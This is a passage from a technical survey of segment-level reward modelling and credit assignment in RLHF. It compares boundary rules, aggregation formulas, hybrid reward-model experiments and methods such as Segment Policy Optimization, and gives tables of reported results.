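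Finding the boundary takes almost no extra work, because the training software already records which tokens came from the policy and which came from the tools. The policy's last uninterrupted run of tokens is the final answer, or "summary", and everything it wrote before that is the tool part. With several tool calls, the tool part consists of separate runs, so it isn't strictly a segment. If the policy never calls a tool, the whole response is the summary. Zhan and colleagues say the method would need a trained segmenter for tasks such as inline code generation, where the parts have no clear boundary.

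The tool reward comes from rules that compare the calls with reference calls, and the summary reward from a frozen language model that acts as a judge. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the same data and rewards under both methods, with three runs each:

| Benchmark | Ordinary GRPO | SLCA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toucan-Test | 76.6% | 79.1% |
| Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard | 68.4% | 69.8% |
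| τ²-Bench | 31.9% | 41.0% |

The Toucan-Test result is partly circular, because success there means passing a threshold on the same tool score that the policy was trained on. τ²-Bench, where the model must work with a simulated user to complete a task, is a more independent test. SLCA-GRPO changes both how rewards are normalized and which tokens receive them, but in a separate control on τ²-Bench, keeping the summary reward away from the tool tokens accounted for 5.5 points. The benefit may depend on the model, since the gain on this benchmark was 10.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and only 1.1 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

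This is the best evidence here that function matters, though it applies to a case with an obvious boundary and a separate reward for each side. Separating the rewards also means that if a tool call leads to a wrong answer and the rules don't detect the mistake, the summary's low score can't reduce the call's reward.

### Text that mixes prose and code

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *BoundRL*, trained a segmenter for text without such clear markers. The texts were prompts for language models, which mix instructions with code, data and placeholders. Human annotators divided the prompts into parts such as instructions, examples and output formats. BoundRL writes a label and the first few tokens of each part, and a program then finds those tokens in the original. This takes about 119 output tokens per prompt, compared with about 1,170 when a model copies out every segment in full.

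To show that sentences are inadequate for such text, Li, Shen and colleagues built a baseline that splits the prompt into sentences and looks up the correct label for each one. Even with that advantage, it did badly at reproducing the annotators' segments exactly:

| Method | Exact match, synthetic prompts | Exact match, real prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the correct labels | 2.7 | 5.2 |
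| Claude 4 Sonnet, best prompting result | 22.8 | 18.3 |
| BoundRL, 1.7 billion parameters | 77.3 | 47.3 |

The scores are F1 out of 100, and one misplaced character makes a segment count as wrong. The sentence baseline reached 90.3 and 92.2 when scored character by character, so most of the text got the right label. A reward model might still work with boundaries that are a few characters off, unless they fall inside a number or an expression.

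BoundRL performed worse on real prompts, and a similar segmenter may also do worse in RLHF, where the policy's text keeps changing. BoundRL discards a segment if it can't find the segment's starting tokens. On real prompts, the segments recovered by the 1.7-billion-parameter version covered only 90.6% of the text, and text outside every segment would get no reward. A segmenter for responses would also need new annotations, and people don't always see the same units, since annotators agreed on 89% of the prompt data.

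### Dividing a reward without training a new reward model

None of these methods trains a reward model to score its units. They divide or redirect a reward that comes from somewhere else:

| Method | Unit | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Token, constituent or sentence | Response-level reward model |
| Wen and colleagues | Atomic claim | The policy's own fact-checking against documents |
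| Han and colleagues | Paragraph | Check of the final answer |
| Zhan and colleagues | Tool calls and summary | Rules for the calls, a frozen language model for the summary |

BoundRL rewards good segmentation and doesn't train a policy to write responses. A brief search found no preference reward model that scores discourse units or atomic claims, although one may exist. HARPO's model, which predicts hallucinated spans, comes closest. *BALTO* (2026) describes token-level rewards for reducing hallucination as "underexplored".

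A claim-level reward model looks feasible. An average over claim scores would work with the Bradley–Terry loss even if the claims overlapped. Policy training is harder because the rewards have to go on particular tokens, but Wen and colleagues' matching method could place them in most cases. The larger obstacle may be the computation needed to extract claims. With a preference dataset the size of Yin and colleagues', a language model would have to process about 1.4 million responses before reward training could start, and then every response the policy generated.

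## How boundaries affect reward-model accuracy

A reward model can rank two complete responses correctly and still be wrong about which sentences made one of them better. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher total score. Segment accuracy is how well each segment's score matches its quality, and researchers can measure it only with labels for individual segments.

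The usual benchmarks measure how well reward models rank responses. Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on the original RewardBench. Their RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with their performance in best-of-N sampling (generating N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one) and in PPO. Ranking accuracy is therefore useful, but PPO with a segment-level reward model also depends on the individual segment scores, which these benchmarks don't measure.

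Most of the evidence about segment accuracy in reward models trained on preferences comes from selected examples. Yin and colleagues show a text about earthquakes that repeats a sentence several times. Their segment-level model gives the repetitions low rewards, while the token-level model gives some of the repeated tokens high rewards. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu et al.) shows a model that rewards two pieces of practical advice for a struggling student and penalizes a complaint about school. Both examples are encouraging, but neither paper measures how often the segment scores are right.

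### Many segment scores fit the same preferences

A preference between whole responses constrains only the aggregated score. Suppose a model scores the two sentences about whales at 1.0 and −0.8, and the response score is their sum, 0.2. Scores of 0.1 and 0.1 would give the same sum and therefore the same predicted preferences, even though the false sentence would then score as high as the true one.

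More preference data doesn't remove this freedom. Take any set of segment scores that fits the data, and choose a number g for each cut, with g equal to 0 at the start and end of the response. Then add to each segment's score the change in g from its start to its end. The changes cancel over the whole response:

(g₁ − 0) + (g₂ − g₁) + … + (0 − gₙ₋₁) = 0

The sum and average of the segment scores are unchanged. In the whale example, setting g to −0.9 at the cut between the sentences changes the scores from 1.0 and −0.8 to 0.1 and 0.1. A reward model can learn such a shift because its score at each cut may depend on all the text so far. In statistical terms, the preferences don't identify the segment scores.

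In practice, the scores aren't completely arbitrary. If absurd weights appear in many rejected responses and few preferred ones, the simplest pattern for a neural network to learn is probably to score them low. Sensible segment scores therefore depend on the network's tendency to learn simple patterns, and boundary rules may differ in how much they help it find those patterns. The pattern is easier to find when a rule isolates the absurd weight as a recurring segment than when it groups the weight with varying text. This is a reasonable argument for meaningful boundaries, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

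Other methods choose one division of the reward by a fixed principle. Cao and colleagues use the Shapley value in SCAR, and *S2T-RLHF* models the division as a bargaining problem between sentences over a fixed total. It estimates each sentence's influence by slightly changing the sentence's meaning and observing how the response-level score changes. Both methods preserve the total, so we can't use preferences between whole responses to determine which division is more accurate.

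Segment labels would solve the problem, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes training on them with ordinary regression or classification, but it notes that segment-level preference data is hard to get. Wu and colleagues paid for annotations, so they could measure segment accuracy directly. Their results can't show which unit is better, though, because the sentence and sub-sentence models were built to detect different errors.

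### How the aggregation function decides whether cuts matter

When each segment's reward is the difference between the scores at its end and its start, adding up the rewards cancels the intermediate scores. Moving, adding or removing a cut therefore has no effect on training, and all boundary rules give the same ranking accuracy. This is still true if every difference is multiplied by the same constant.

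The cuts begin to matter when the weights differ. Let rᵢ be the score of the text through segment i, r₀ the score of the prompt, and wᵢ the weight of segment i. Rearranging the weighted sum gives:

w₁(r₁ − r₀) + … + wₙ(rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = wₙrₙ − w₁r₀ + (w₁ − w₂)r₁ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)rₙ₋₁

The score at an internal cut affects the result in proportion to the difference between the weights on either side of the cut. In the earlier whale example, the cut mattered only because the two weights, 0.3 and 0.7, differed.

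Qiu and colleagues say that averaging difference rewards reduces to a response-level model, but their formula, (rₙ − r₀)/n, divides by the number of sentences n. The average therefore depends on how many cuts there are, though not on where they fall. If the prompt scores 0, a six-sentence response scoring 3 averages 0.5, while a two-sentence response scoring 2 averages 1. The prompt's score also doesn't cancel when two responses are compared, unless they have the same number of sentences.

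Averaging separate segment scores makes the result more sensitive to the cuts. Consider this answer to a question about boiling an egg:

```
Cut at the ends of sentences:
[Boil it for seven minutes.]                        +2
[People have eaten eggs for centuries, hens lay
most of them, and children like to paint them.]     −1
Average: 0.5

Cut at commas as well:
[Boil it for seven minutes.]                        +2
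[People have eaten eggs for centuries,]             −1
[hens lay most of them,]                            −1
[and children like to paint them.]                  −1
Average: −0.25
```

A rival answer with an average score of 0.2 loses to the first version and beats the second, although both versions have the same text, because the irrelevant part counts for half of the average in the first and three quarters in the second.

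When segment scores are averaged, the boundary rule also affects how much each part of the response counts. Cutting at commas gives more weight to lists, entropy-based cuts give more weight to stretches where the model was often uncertain, and fixed windows weight text by its length. Some of these weightings may be useful, since uncertain stretches might contain more of the important choices. But a good result could then come from the weighting rather than from using segments that are complete units of meaning. Weighting each segment by its number of tokens would remove most of this effect.

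Training can partly compensate, because the reward model learns its scores with the cuts already in place. In the egg answer, it could score the irrelevant clauses near 0 instead of −1, which would bring the average back to 0.5. But the right adjustment depends on how many segments the response has, and a left-to-right model scores the first segment before processing the rest. Compensation also makes the scores less useful as judgments of quality, because setting off an irrelevant clause with commas shouldn't make its score neutral.

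### What happened when the aggregation changed

Qiu and colleagues tested their two additions, difference rewards and learned weights, by removing one or both. The version with neither averages the scores at sentence ends, much like the average that Yin and colleagues use with entropy segments.

This version reached 40.10%, compared with 44.0% for the response-level model. The paper's text doesn't name the measure, but these are probably win rates against the full method, since 40% accuracy on pairs would be worse than guessing.

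The weakness of the plain average has a possible explanation. Each score covers all the text up to its cut, so early sentences influence every score in the average and the last sentence influences only one. If dᵢ is the change in score across sentence i, the average is:

r₀ + d₁ + d₂(n − 1)/n + … + dₙ/n

In a ten-sentence response, a change in score at the last sentence counts a tenth as much as the same change at the first. The model could learn to avoid this by scoring mainly the latest sentence, but its architecture doesn't require that.

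A further experiment in the appendix undermines the result. Here, Qiu and colleagues removed the special marker at each sentence end and read the scores from the last ordinary token instead. They then compared the trained policies with the one trained on response-level rewards:

| Sentence scores and aggregation, without the marker | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at sentence ends, average | 57.63% | 49.78% |
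| Scores at sentence ends, learned weights | 52.67% | 49.76% |
| Difference rewards, learned weights | 54.91% | 52.24% |

Without the marker, the simple average had the highest raw win rate, although it had lost to response-level rewards when the marker was present. The paper calls its full method best on both measures, but in the table it leads only on the length-controlled one, where the three figures are so close that the differences could be due to chance. One training run per version isn't enough to establish which aggregation function is best, but the results do suggest that details such as the marker can matter as much as the aggregation.

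The evidence for the sentence-level model is stronger on ranking. Besides its gain on RewardBench, it did well at choosing the best of 32 sampled answers, which requires only a total score for each. Its choices beat the policy's default answers by over 5 points more than the other reward models' choices did. Like the RewardBench comparison, this one can't separate the effect of sentence boundaries from that of the learned weights introduced with them.

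### Using a reward model at different cuts from its training

Four hybrid experiments separate reward-model training from policy training by using a reward model trained on one kind of unit to reward another kind.

| Hybrid | Reward model trained on | Policy receives a reward for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, "Bandit as Segment" | Whole responses | Each entropy segment | 14.39% length-controlled win rate |
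| Yin and colleagues, "Segment as Bandit" | Entropy segments | The whole response | 27.15% length-controlled win rate |
| Qiu and colleagues, "Res2Sent" | Whole responses | Each sentence | Lost to the sentence-level policy 76.5% of the time (59.5% length-controlled) |
| Qiu and colleagues, "Sent2Res" | Sentences | The whole response | Lost to the sentence-level policy 55.8% of the time (53.4% length-controlled) |

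For comparison, Yin and colleagues got 31.05% when they used entropy segments in both stages, 27.05% when they used whole responses in both, and 18.89% before PPO. Using a response-level model to score segments therefore left the policy worse than it was before PPO. Its answers also shrank from 1,473 characters to 691.

Something besides inaccurate scores probably contributed to that collapse. A response-level model's output at each cut scores everything written so far, so Yin's method counts the early text repeatedly when it adds these outputs over the segments. If the normalized scores are typically negative, each extra segment also lowers the total, and the policy can avoid that by stopping early.

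Res2Sent avoids the repeated counting by using differences, but it also worked badly. The sentence-level policy beat the Res2Sent policy 76.5% of the time and the SFT model 79.1% of the time, so using the response-level model this way achieved very little. In the same paper, a policy trained with an ordinary response-level model that rewarded whole responses lost to the sentence-level policy only 58.5% of the time.

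The difference rewards in Res2Sent add up to the ordinary response-level reward, apart from the prompt's score. Ignoring the KL penalty, the reward-to-go for a token in sentence i is rₙ − rᵢ₋₁, compared with rₙ under response-level training. The subtracted score depends only on text written before the sentence began, so in principle subtracting it shouldn't favor one continuation over another. But if the score is a poor estimate, it adds noise to every update. The result therefore fits the paper's explanation that a model trained on complete responses makes errors on incomplete ones.

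The reverse hybrids worked much better. Segment as Bandit matched ordinary response-level training almost exactly, while Sent2Res had a slightly higher raw win rate but a slightly lower one after the length correction. Training on segments apparently doesn't make a reward model worse at scoring whole responses, but it doesn't clearly improve the resulting policy unless the policy also gets its rewards by segment. So better ranking probably wasn't the main source of the gain in Yin's experiments.

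A reward model should be trained and used with the same boundary rule, but some methods that reuse existing process reward models don't do this. According to Ding and colleagues, researchers usually find the steps for such models by looking for explicit markers like "Step", whereas PRPO uses an existing model to score segments that end at entropy peaks. PRPO's results with equal and random cuts were very poor, perhaps partly because those cuts are even less like the ones in the reward model's training data.

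### Why scores on unfinished text can be wrong

An ordinary reward model outputs a score at every token, but training uses only the last one, so the earlier scores need not mean anything. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested whether they do by checking if the scores halfway through a pair of responses predicted which response was preferred.

Nikulkov then trained new models with two additional terms in the loss. One pulls the score at each token toward the final score, and the other pulls it toward the score at the next token. Both kinds of model used the same preference pairs:

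| Base model | Ordinary, full response | Ordinary, halfway | New loss, full response | New loss, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 84.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 89.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so most of the ordinary models' halfway scores were useless for ranking. The first half of a response must contain a lot of information relevant to ranking, because the retrained models used it. Some of that information may be superficial, for instance if preferred responses tend to come from a model with a recognizable style.

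These results weaken the case for carefully placed boundaries. The halfway point is arbitrary and will often fall mid-sentence. If a reward model has learned to score every position, it may not need the text to stop at the end of a thought. But the halfway test averages over many cuts, so it could hide bad scores at awkward places, such as inside "2.5".

Nikulkov's models predict a response's final score from how similar responses usually continue. After "weigh about 2.5", such a model might give a fairly high score because "tonnes" is likely to follow, then lower it at "kg". The segment containing "kg" would receive the penalty, even if a cut separated it from the number. In one example from the paper, a list of Fibonacci numbers contains 10 where 8 should be. The score from Nikulkov's model drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow, while the ordinary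 model's score jumps around throughout.

Other research suggests that some early errors are unavoidable because the opening words don't reveal which response will end up better. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in each HH-RLHF pair to the same length and checked whether response-level reward models still favored the eventual winner. They did so 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, standing in for human judges, saw only the partial texts and favored the eventual winner less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. The reward models agreed with these judges on more than 65% of the partial texts, so they could judge the visible text to some extent.

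Some studies report better results for scoring partial text. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of a response's first 100 tokens and the score of the whole response. This overstates how reliable partial scores are, because the partial and full texts are identical for responses shorter than 100 tokens. The correlation also seems to pool responses to different prompts. If some prompts get high-scoring answers from almost any model, the correlation will be high even when partial scores are poor at ranking answers to the same prompt.

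*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) finds, in a test of only 50 prompts, that the correlation between partial and final scores rises steadily as more fixed-size blocks become visible. This fits Xie's finding that longer prefixes are more informative, and suggests that segment scores will be least reliable at the start of a response, whatever the boundary rule.

Awkward cuts may cause a separate kind of error. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) warns that a partial response can score lower than one with worse content because it ends in an incomplete word. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about valid reasoning steps that a program cuts at syntactically awkward points. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement of the error. A simple test would be to cut the same text at neighboring positions and see how much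 the score falls when a cut splits a word, a number or an equation.

One remedy is to train on partial responses. Xie and colleagues cut preference pairs at random positions and labeled each partial pair with the preference between the full responses. They discarded partial pairs that a separate reward model ranked the other way, and gave more weight to those it ranked with high confidence. Their model improved the results of existing search methods by 3.6% to 10.3% in GPT-4's evaluation.

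*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) shows that a model trained this way may still give a higher score to an opening that can't lead to the best answer. For example, one opening might lead to an excellent answer once and to bad answers nine times, while another always leads to a mediocre answer. A model trained on all these responses may well score the second opening higher, although the best answer starts with the first. That ranking could be right for a weak policy but wrong for one that has learned to continue well.

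### Tests with labels for each step

Mathematics is the main field with step-by-step labels. The ProcessBench benchmark contains written solutions, already divided into steps, and a model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. This comes close to measuring segment accuracy, but process reward models usually score the whole solution so far, not just the latest step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, defines a step's score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given all the steps up to that point. A sound step that follows a fatal error should therefore get a low score.

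Nikulkov used ProcessBench to test models that had learned only from whether each solution's final answer was correct:

| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Individual steps | 78.3 |
| Nikulkov's model, 8B | Final answers | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM (better version), 8B | Final answers | 43.2 |
| ABC, 8B | Final answers | 24.7 |

The best model has nine times as many parameters as the others, so step labels don't account for the whole gap. Still, the results for the three smaller models show that it is hard to learn where an error lies from outcome labels alone, and that some methods do it much better than others. ABC, which divides a reward according to the model's attention weights, did much worse than the other two. All four models scored the same predefined steps, so the results can't show which boundaries work best.

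### Comparisons that come close

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compared entropy boundaries with other ways of dividing solutions into steps. Their model, EDU-PRM, is trained on solutions that branch at tokens with entropy above 1.0. They retrained two earlier process reward models, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, on the same problems and base models. The 72-billion-parameter EDU-PRM beat both and judged 88.4% of solutions correctly on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

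That figure measures how accurately the model classified solutions as correct or incorrect, not whether it could find the error. The methods also sampled and labeled their solutions differently. At each uncertain token, EDU-PRM branches into the two most likely options, producing pairs of solutions that are identical up to that point. These pairs could be good training data even if the entropy peaks were poor places to end a segment.

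Liu and colleagues tested AdaptiveStep's ranking accuracy by having it choose among sampled solutions. On math, it did best in three of four comparisons, but the other models were published by other groups and had different training data. The code experiment was better controlled because it compared AdaptiveStep with a model trained on the same data with a score only at the end of each program. AdaptiveStep chose better programs. This supports using internal cuts in a process reward model, but it doesn't show that low-probability tokens are the right places to cut.

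Two other papers compare units but don't measure reward-model accuracy. *Believe Your Model* tries windows of 256 to 2,048 tokens, line breaks, paragraph breaks and high-entropy tokens within one method, and finds paragraphs the most suitable. The cuts only determine when the method checks confidence, so no reward model is involved, and the paper attributes the differences mainly to how often each rule led the model to reflect on its reasoning. *Text2Grad* (2025) trains a summarization policy on rewards for spans of text and finds that they work much better than rewards for individual tokens. In the token version, about 70% of tokens received a label, and most of these were verbs and function words rather than meaningful phrases. This suggests the token labels were inaccurate, but the experiment measured summary quality.

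A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains preference reward models under several boundary rules, holds everything else fixed and reports the models' accuracy. The cutoff experiment by Yin and colleagues comes closest. They suggest that the lowest cutoff made reward modeling less accurate, but they report results only for the trained policies, and a weaker policy could have other causes.

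Measuring ranking accuracy would take fairly little compute, because it needs no policy training. Yin's program can already produce token-level, segment-level and response-level models by changing one entropy cutoff. Researchers could add sentences, fixed windows and shuffled segment lengths, train a model on each, and test the models on the same held-out preference pairs. They should compare them using both a plain average and a token-weighted average, because with a plain average, moving the boundaries also changes how much each part of the response counts.

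Segment accuracy is harder to compare across rules because the segments differ. One solution is to give every token its segment's score and check whether tokens inside labeled errors score lower than the rest. Wu and colleagues' annotations would suit this test because they mark the exact text of each error. Very long segments would rightly do badly, because an error and the correct text around it would get the same score.

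## How boundaries affect credit assignment

Even if a reward model scores every segment correctly, the policy still has to learn which tokens in a segment account for its score. A boundary rule affects this through the number of segments and where they begin and end. Papers that propose a new rule usually attribute their gains to where it places the cuts, but most of their experiments also change the number of cuts.

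### One penalty in the whale answer

Suppose the reward model gives −1 to the segment that contains the false weight and 0 to every other segment, and each reward goes on the segment's last token. With five-token windows, the penalty falls on "about 2.5 kg", where the claim becomes false. Leaving out the KL penalty, the 23 tokens get these rewards-to-go:

| Boundary rule | Segment with the penalty | Reward-to-go of −1 | Reward-to-go of 0 |
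|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | "They breathe air … at birth." (18 tokens) | All 23 tokens | None |
| Clauses | "and weigh about 2.5 kg at birth." (10 tokens) | All 23 tokens | None |
| Five-token windows | "about 2.5 kg" (5 tokens) | First 20 tokens | "at birth." |

"Whales are mammals" gets −1 under every rule because reward-to-go includes all later rewards. Extra cuts can keep a penalty from reaching the text after the penalized segment, but not the text before it.

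Spreading the penalty over the segment, as Yin and colleagues do, doesn't solve this and also reduces the blame assigned to the error itself. With sentence cuts, "They" still has a reward-to-go of −1, but "kg", the token that makes the claim false, has only −0.22, because most of the penalty has already been applied to earlier tokens.

A value baseline is what protects the earlier text. Suppose the policy gives a wrong weight in one answer out of five, regardless of what it wrote before the number. The expected reward is then −0.2 at every point before the error. A segment's advantage is the reward it receives, plus the value predicted at its end, minus the value predicted at its start:

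"Whales are mammals.": 0 + (−0.2) − (−0.2) = 0

Segment with the false weight: −1 + 0 − (−0.2) = −0.8

All three boundary rules give the first sentence an advantage of 0, but they now apply the −0.8 to different numbers of tokens: 18 with sentence cuts, 10 with clause cuts and 5 with windows. With sentence cuts, "breathe air" gets the same penalty as "2.5 kg". With clause cuts, "at birth" gets that penalty too, and with windows the only other word penalized is "about".

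The windows do best here partly by luck. If the answer starts with "Yes,", the penalty falls on "5 kg at birth." and misses the "2." before it. This isn't a serious error, because after "2." the policy could still have gone on to write "tonnes". The assumption of a constant −0.2 also favors the windows. If the policy could have left the weight out, its expected reward would fall at "weigh", and the windows would assign that drop to all of "their young, and weigh".

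With an accurate value function, this sharing of blame adds noise but no bias. In the four answers out of five that give a correct weight, the segment's advantage is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. The average advantage for "breathe air" is therefore 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, even under sentence cuts. Larger segments expose more tokens to this noise, which averages out only over repeated samples.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a similar property when training agents. A judge model picks a segment that may have been decisive, and the method estimates that segment's advantage from the outcomes of later attempts. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimate is unbiased whichever segment the judge picks, so a poor choice wastes evaluation effort but does not assign false credit.

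Reward segments don't have this protection, because more samples won't correct a reward model that consistently gives low scores to text that stops mid-number.

### The case for simply making fewer decisions

Chai and colleagues' macro actions improved on ordinary PPO even when the cuts ignored the content, which suggests that the number of decisions matters by itself. The usual explanation involves PPO's formula for advantages, called generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Written out for the first token, with no discount, it is:

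A₁ = δ₁ + λδ₂ + λ²δ₃ + …

Each decision has one δ. In a 100-token response, the final reward enters through δ₁₀₀, so it reaches the first token with a weight of λ⁹⁹. Grouping the tokens into five-token macro actions leaves 20 decisions, so the final reward reaches the first macro action with a weight of λ¹⁹.

| λ | Weight with 100 single tokens | Weight with 20 macro actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00003 | 0.14 |
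| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.95, the macro actions increase the weight about 60-fold, regardless of the text's content. But engineers can get nearly the same weight without segments by raising λ to 0.99. At λ = 1, macro actions don't change the weight.

A tiny weight matters when the value predictions are poor, which is likely early in training and in long responses. If the value function is accurate, a token that ruins the answer immediately lowers the predicted value, so training can identify that token without the final reward.

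The choice of λ can easily distort a comparison. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve problems with images, using λ = 0.99 for its segment method and 0.95 for PPO. In a 300-token response, PPO's final reward would reach the first token with a weight of about 0.0000002. Raising λ to 0.99 would increase this weight to about 0.05, and then cutting the response into 90 segments would increase it to about 0.4.

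On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 27.3% before training, 21.8% after PPO and 46.3% after the segment method. A PPO variant with λ = 0.99 for the policy and a different way of training the value function reached 34.9%, so a large part of the segment method's lead over PPO may not come from using segments.

Gong and colleagues provide a better test, because their method keeps token-level PPO and changes only where λ takes effect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems and averaged its scores over four test sets:

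| Advantage estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 1 | 38.76% |
| PPO, λ adapted to response length | 38.89% |
| λ applied only at segment boundaries | 40.98% |

With λ = 1, the final reward reaches every token at full weight, so the segment method's 2.2-point lead can't come from passing that reward to early tokens more effectively. The length-adapted version sets λ to 1 − 5/l for a response of l tokens, which gives the final reward a weight of about e⁻⁵, or 0.007, at the first token of a long response. The two settings scored almost the same despite first-token weights of 1 and 0.007, which suggests that the weight has little effect on the score.

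Gong and colleagues have a different explanation. Standard GAE uses the value prediction at every token, including many unreliable ones in the middle of a thought, and their method uses fewer of them. To check this, they estimated the true advantage of sampled segments by generating 32 continuations from each end. Their method's estimates correlated better with this reference than GAE's did at any λ they tried. The reference gives every token in a segment the same advantage, which may favor a segment-based method, but the test measures credit assignment directly instead of inferring it from final scores.

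Their theorem supports only a modest gain from length. The upper limit on the bias is proportional to:

1 + (1 − λ) / (e^(M/β) − λ)

M is the segment length, and β controls how quickly value errors grow with distance from the end of the response. The expression is always between 1 and 2, so even very long segments can at most halve the limit. For example, with λ = 0.95 and β = 100, five-token segments would lower it from 1.83 to 1.49.

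The experiments on segment length also suggest that the exact number of cuts isn't critical. Gong and colleagues tried probability thresholds from 0.05 to 0.9 on a 4-billion-parameter model. The thresholds produced very different segment lengths, but every version beat the baselines.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of fixed windows. According to an appendix, 200-token windows, line breaks and low-probability cuts all led to faster learning than PPO with λ = 1, and low-probability cuts were the fastest. According to the conclusion, uniform windows failed to improve sample efficiency in preliminary experiments, which the paper presents as evidence that good placement matters. These may have been different runs. The low-probability segments in the appendix used a threshold of 0.5 and were probably much shorter than 200 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

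### Segment Policy Optimization

Segment Policy Optimization (Guo et al., NeurIPS 2025) gives the most developed argument about where to place boundaries. It trains models on math problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It uses no learned reward model, and the paper leaves RLHF to future work.

For short solutions, the method ends a segment after every five cutpoints, which are tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9. The aim is for each segment to contain about the same number of places where the solution could have gone differently. Spreading cutpoints evenly minimizes the sum of the squared cutpoint counts per segment. For example, splitting ten cutpoints five and five gives a sum of 50, while splitting them nine and one gives 82.

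The program samples nine continuations at each boundary. If three of the nine continuations from a segment's start reach the right answer, and six of the nine from its end do, the segment's advantage is 6/9 − 3/9 ≈ 0.33. These fractions are Monte Carlo estimates (averages over random samples) and replace PPO's value function.

The case for cutting at improbable tokens rests on a simple bound. Let p be the probability of the token the policy wrote, V the chance of success before it, V′ the chance after it, and V° the average chance after the alternatives. Then V = pV′ + (1 − p)V°, so:

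V′ − V = (1 − p)(V′ − V°)

A token with probability p can change the chance of success by at most 1 − p, because that chance lies between 0 and 1. Five tokens with probabilities of 0.99 can therefore change it by at most 0.05 in total. With nine continuations at each end of the segment, the estimate of that change can have a standard error of up to 0.24, so the measured advantage would be almost entirely noise.

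In one of the paper's sample solutions, the model has to find the value of 24 maple trees but multiplies by 600, the number of pines. The probability it assigns to its chosen token drops below 0.9 at the "6". Another line of the solution has no improbable tokens, so giving that line its own segment, as a line-break rule would, wastes samples.

The bound applies to the policy's expected reward, not to a reward model's score. If the policy is almost certain to make a false claim, its expected reward already reflects that before the claim appears, but the reward model's score may fall sharply when it does. The argument therefore doesn't show that improbable tokens are also the right places to read a reward model's scores.

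Guo and colleagues compared three ways of cutting GSM8K solutions, using a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Cutpoints gave higher accuracy than line breaks or three fixed-length segments per solution. The fixed-length version had a larger sampling budget than the cutpoint version, so the cutpoint version must have averaged fewer than three segments. Its higher accuracy with fewer cuts supports the case that placement matters. However, the paper reports the comparison only as training curves, and placement was not the only difference, because the fixed-length segments were all about equally long and the cutpoint segments were not.

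Segment size also affected the results. Ending a segment after every 2 cutpoints worked slightly better than after every 5, and ending one after every 100 worked much worse. GSM8K solutions probably seldom have 100 cutpoints, so the last setting amounts to treating the whole response as one segment. Splitting a response into a few segments therefore seems to help a lot, while further cuts seem to add little.

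Another component of the method, the probability mask, complicates the credit given to segments. The mask restricts the policy update to cutpoints and ignores the other tokens in the segment. Guo and colleagues also added it to GRPO, which has no internal segments:

| Method | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segment Policy Optimization | 55.0% | 56.7% |

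The segment method leads by 9.3 points without the mask but by only 3.1 with it. Choosing which tokens to update can apparently provide much of the benefit of locating credit, without dividing the response. In the whale answer, a mask could keep the penalty off "their young" even if that phrase shared a segment with the false weight.

For long solutions, Guo and colleagues switch to fixed windows. They argue that a window of several hundred tokens will almost always contain some uncertain tokens, so its position matters less. The policy writes six alternative windows, continues each in six ways, and continues each of those in six more, which gives 216 solutions per problem. The method compares windows that follow the same text, and the comparison is fair because the windows are equal in length.

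A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with 600-token windows scored 73.6% on MATH500 when limited to about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. The scores were 82.8% and 75.2% at about 4,000 tokens, but the gap nearly disappeared at 32,000, where they were 84.8% and 84.0%. Arbitrary boundaries were good enough for large gains under tight token limits. However, these runs also used the probability mask and GRPO didn't, so the gains can't be attributed to the windows alone.

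### Newer comparisons of where to cut

Gao and colleagues tested four rules within their segment method, using a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Rule | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 41.60% | 46.09% | 42.13% |
| Written labels such as "Step 1" | 41.60% | 48.10% | 42.77% |
| A fixed number of low-probability tokens | 44.43% | 44.97% | 41.62% |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 52.75% | 47.30% | 45.81% |

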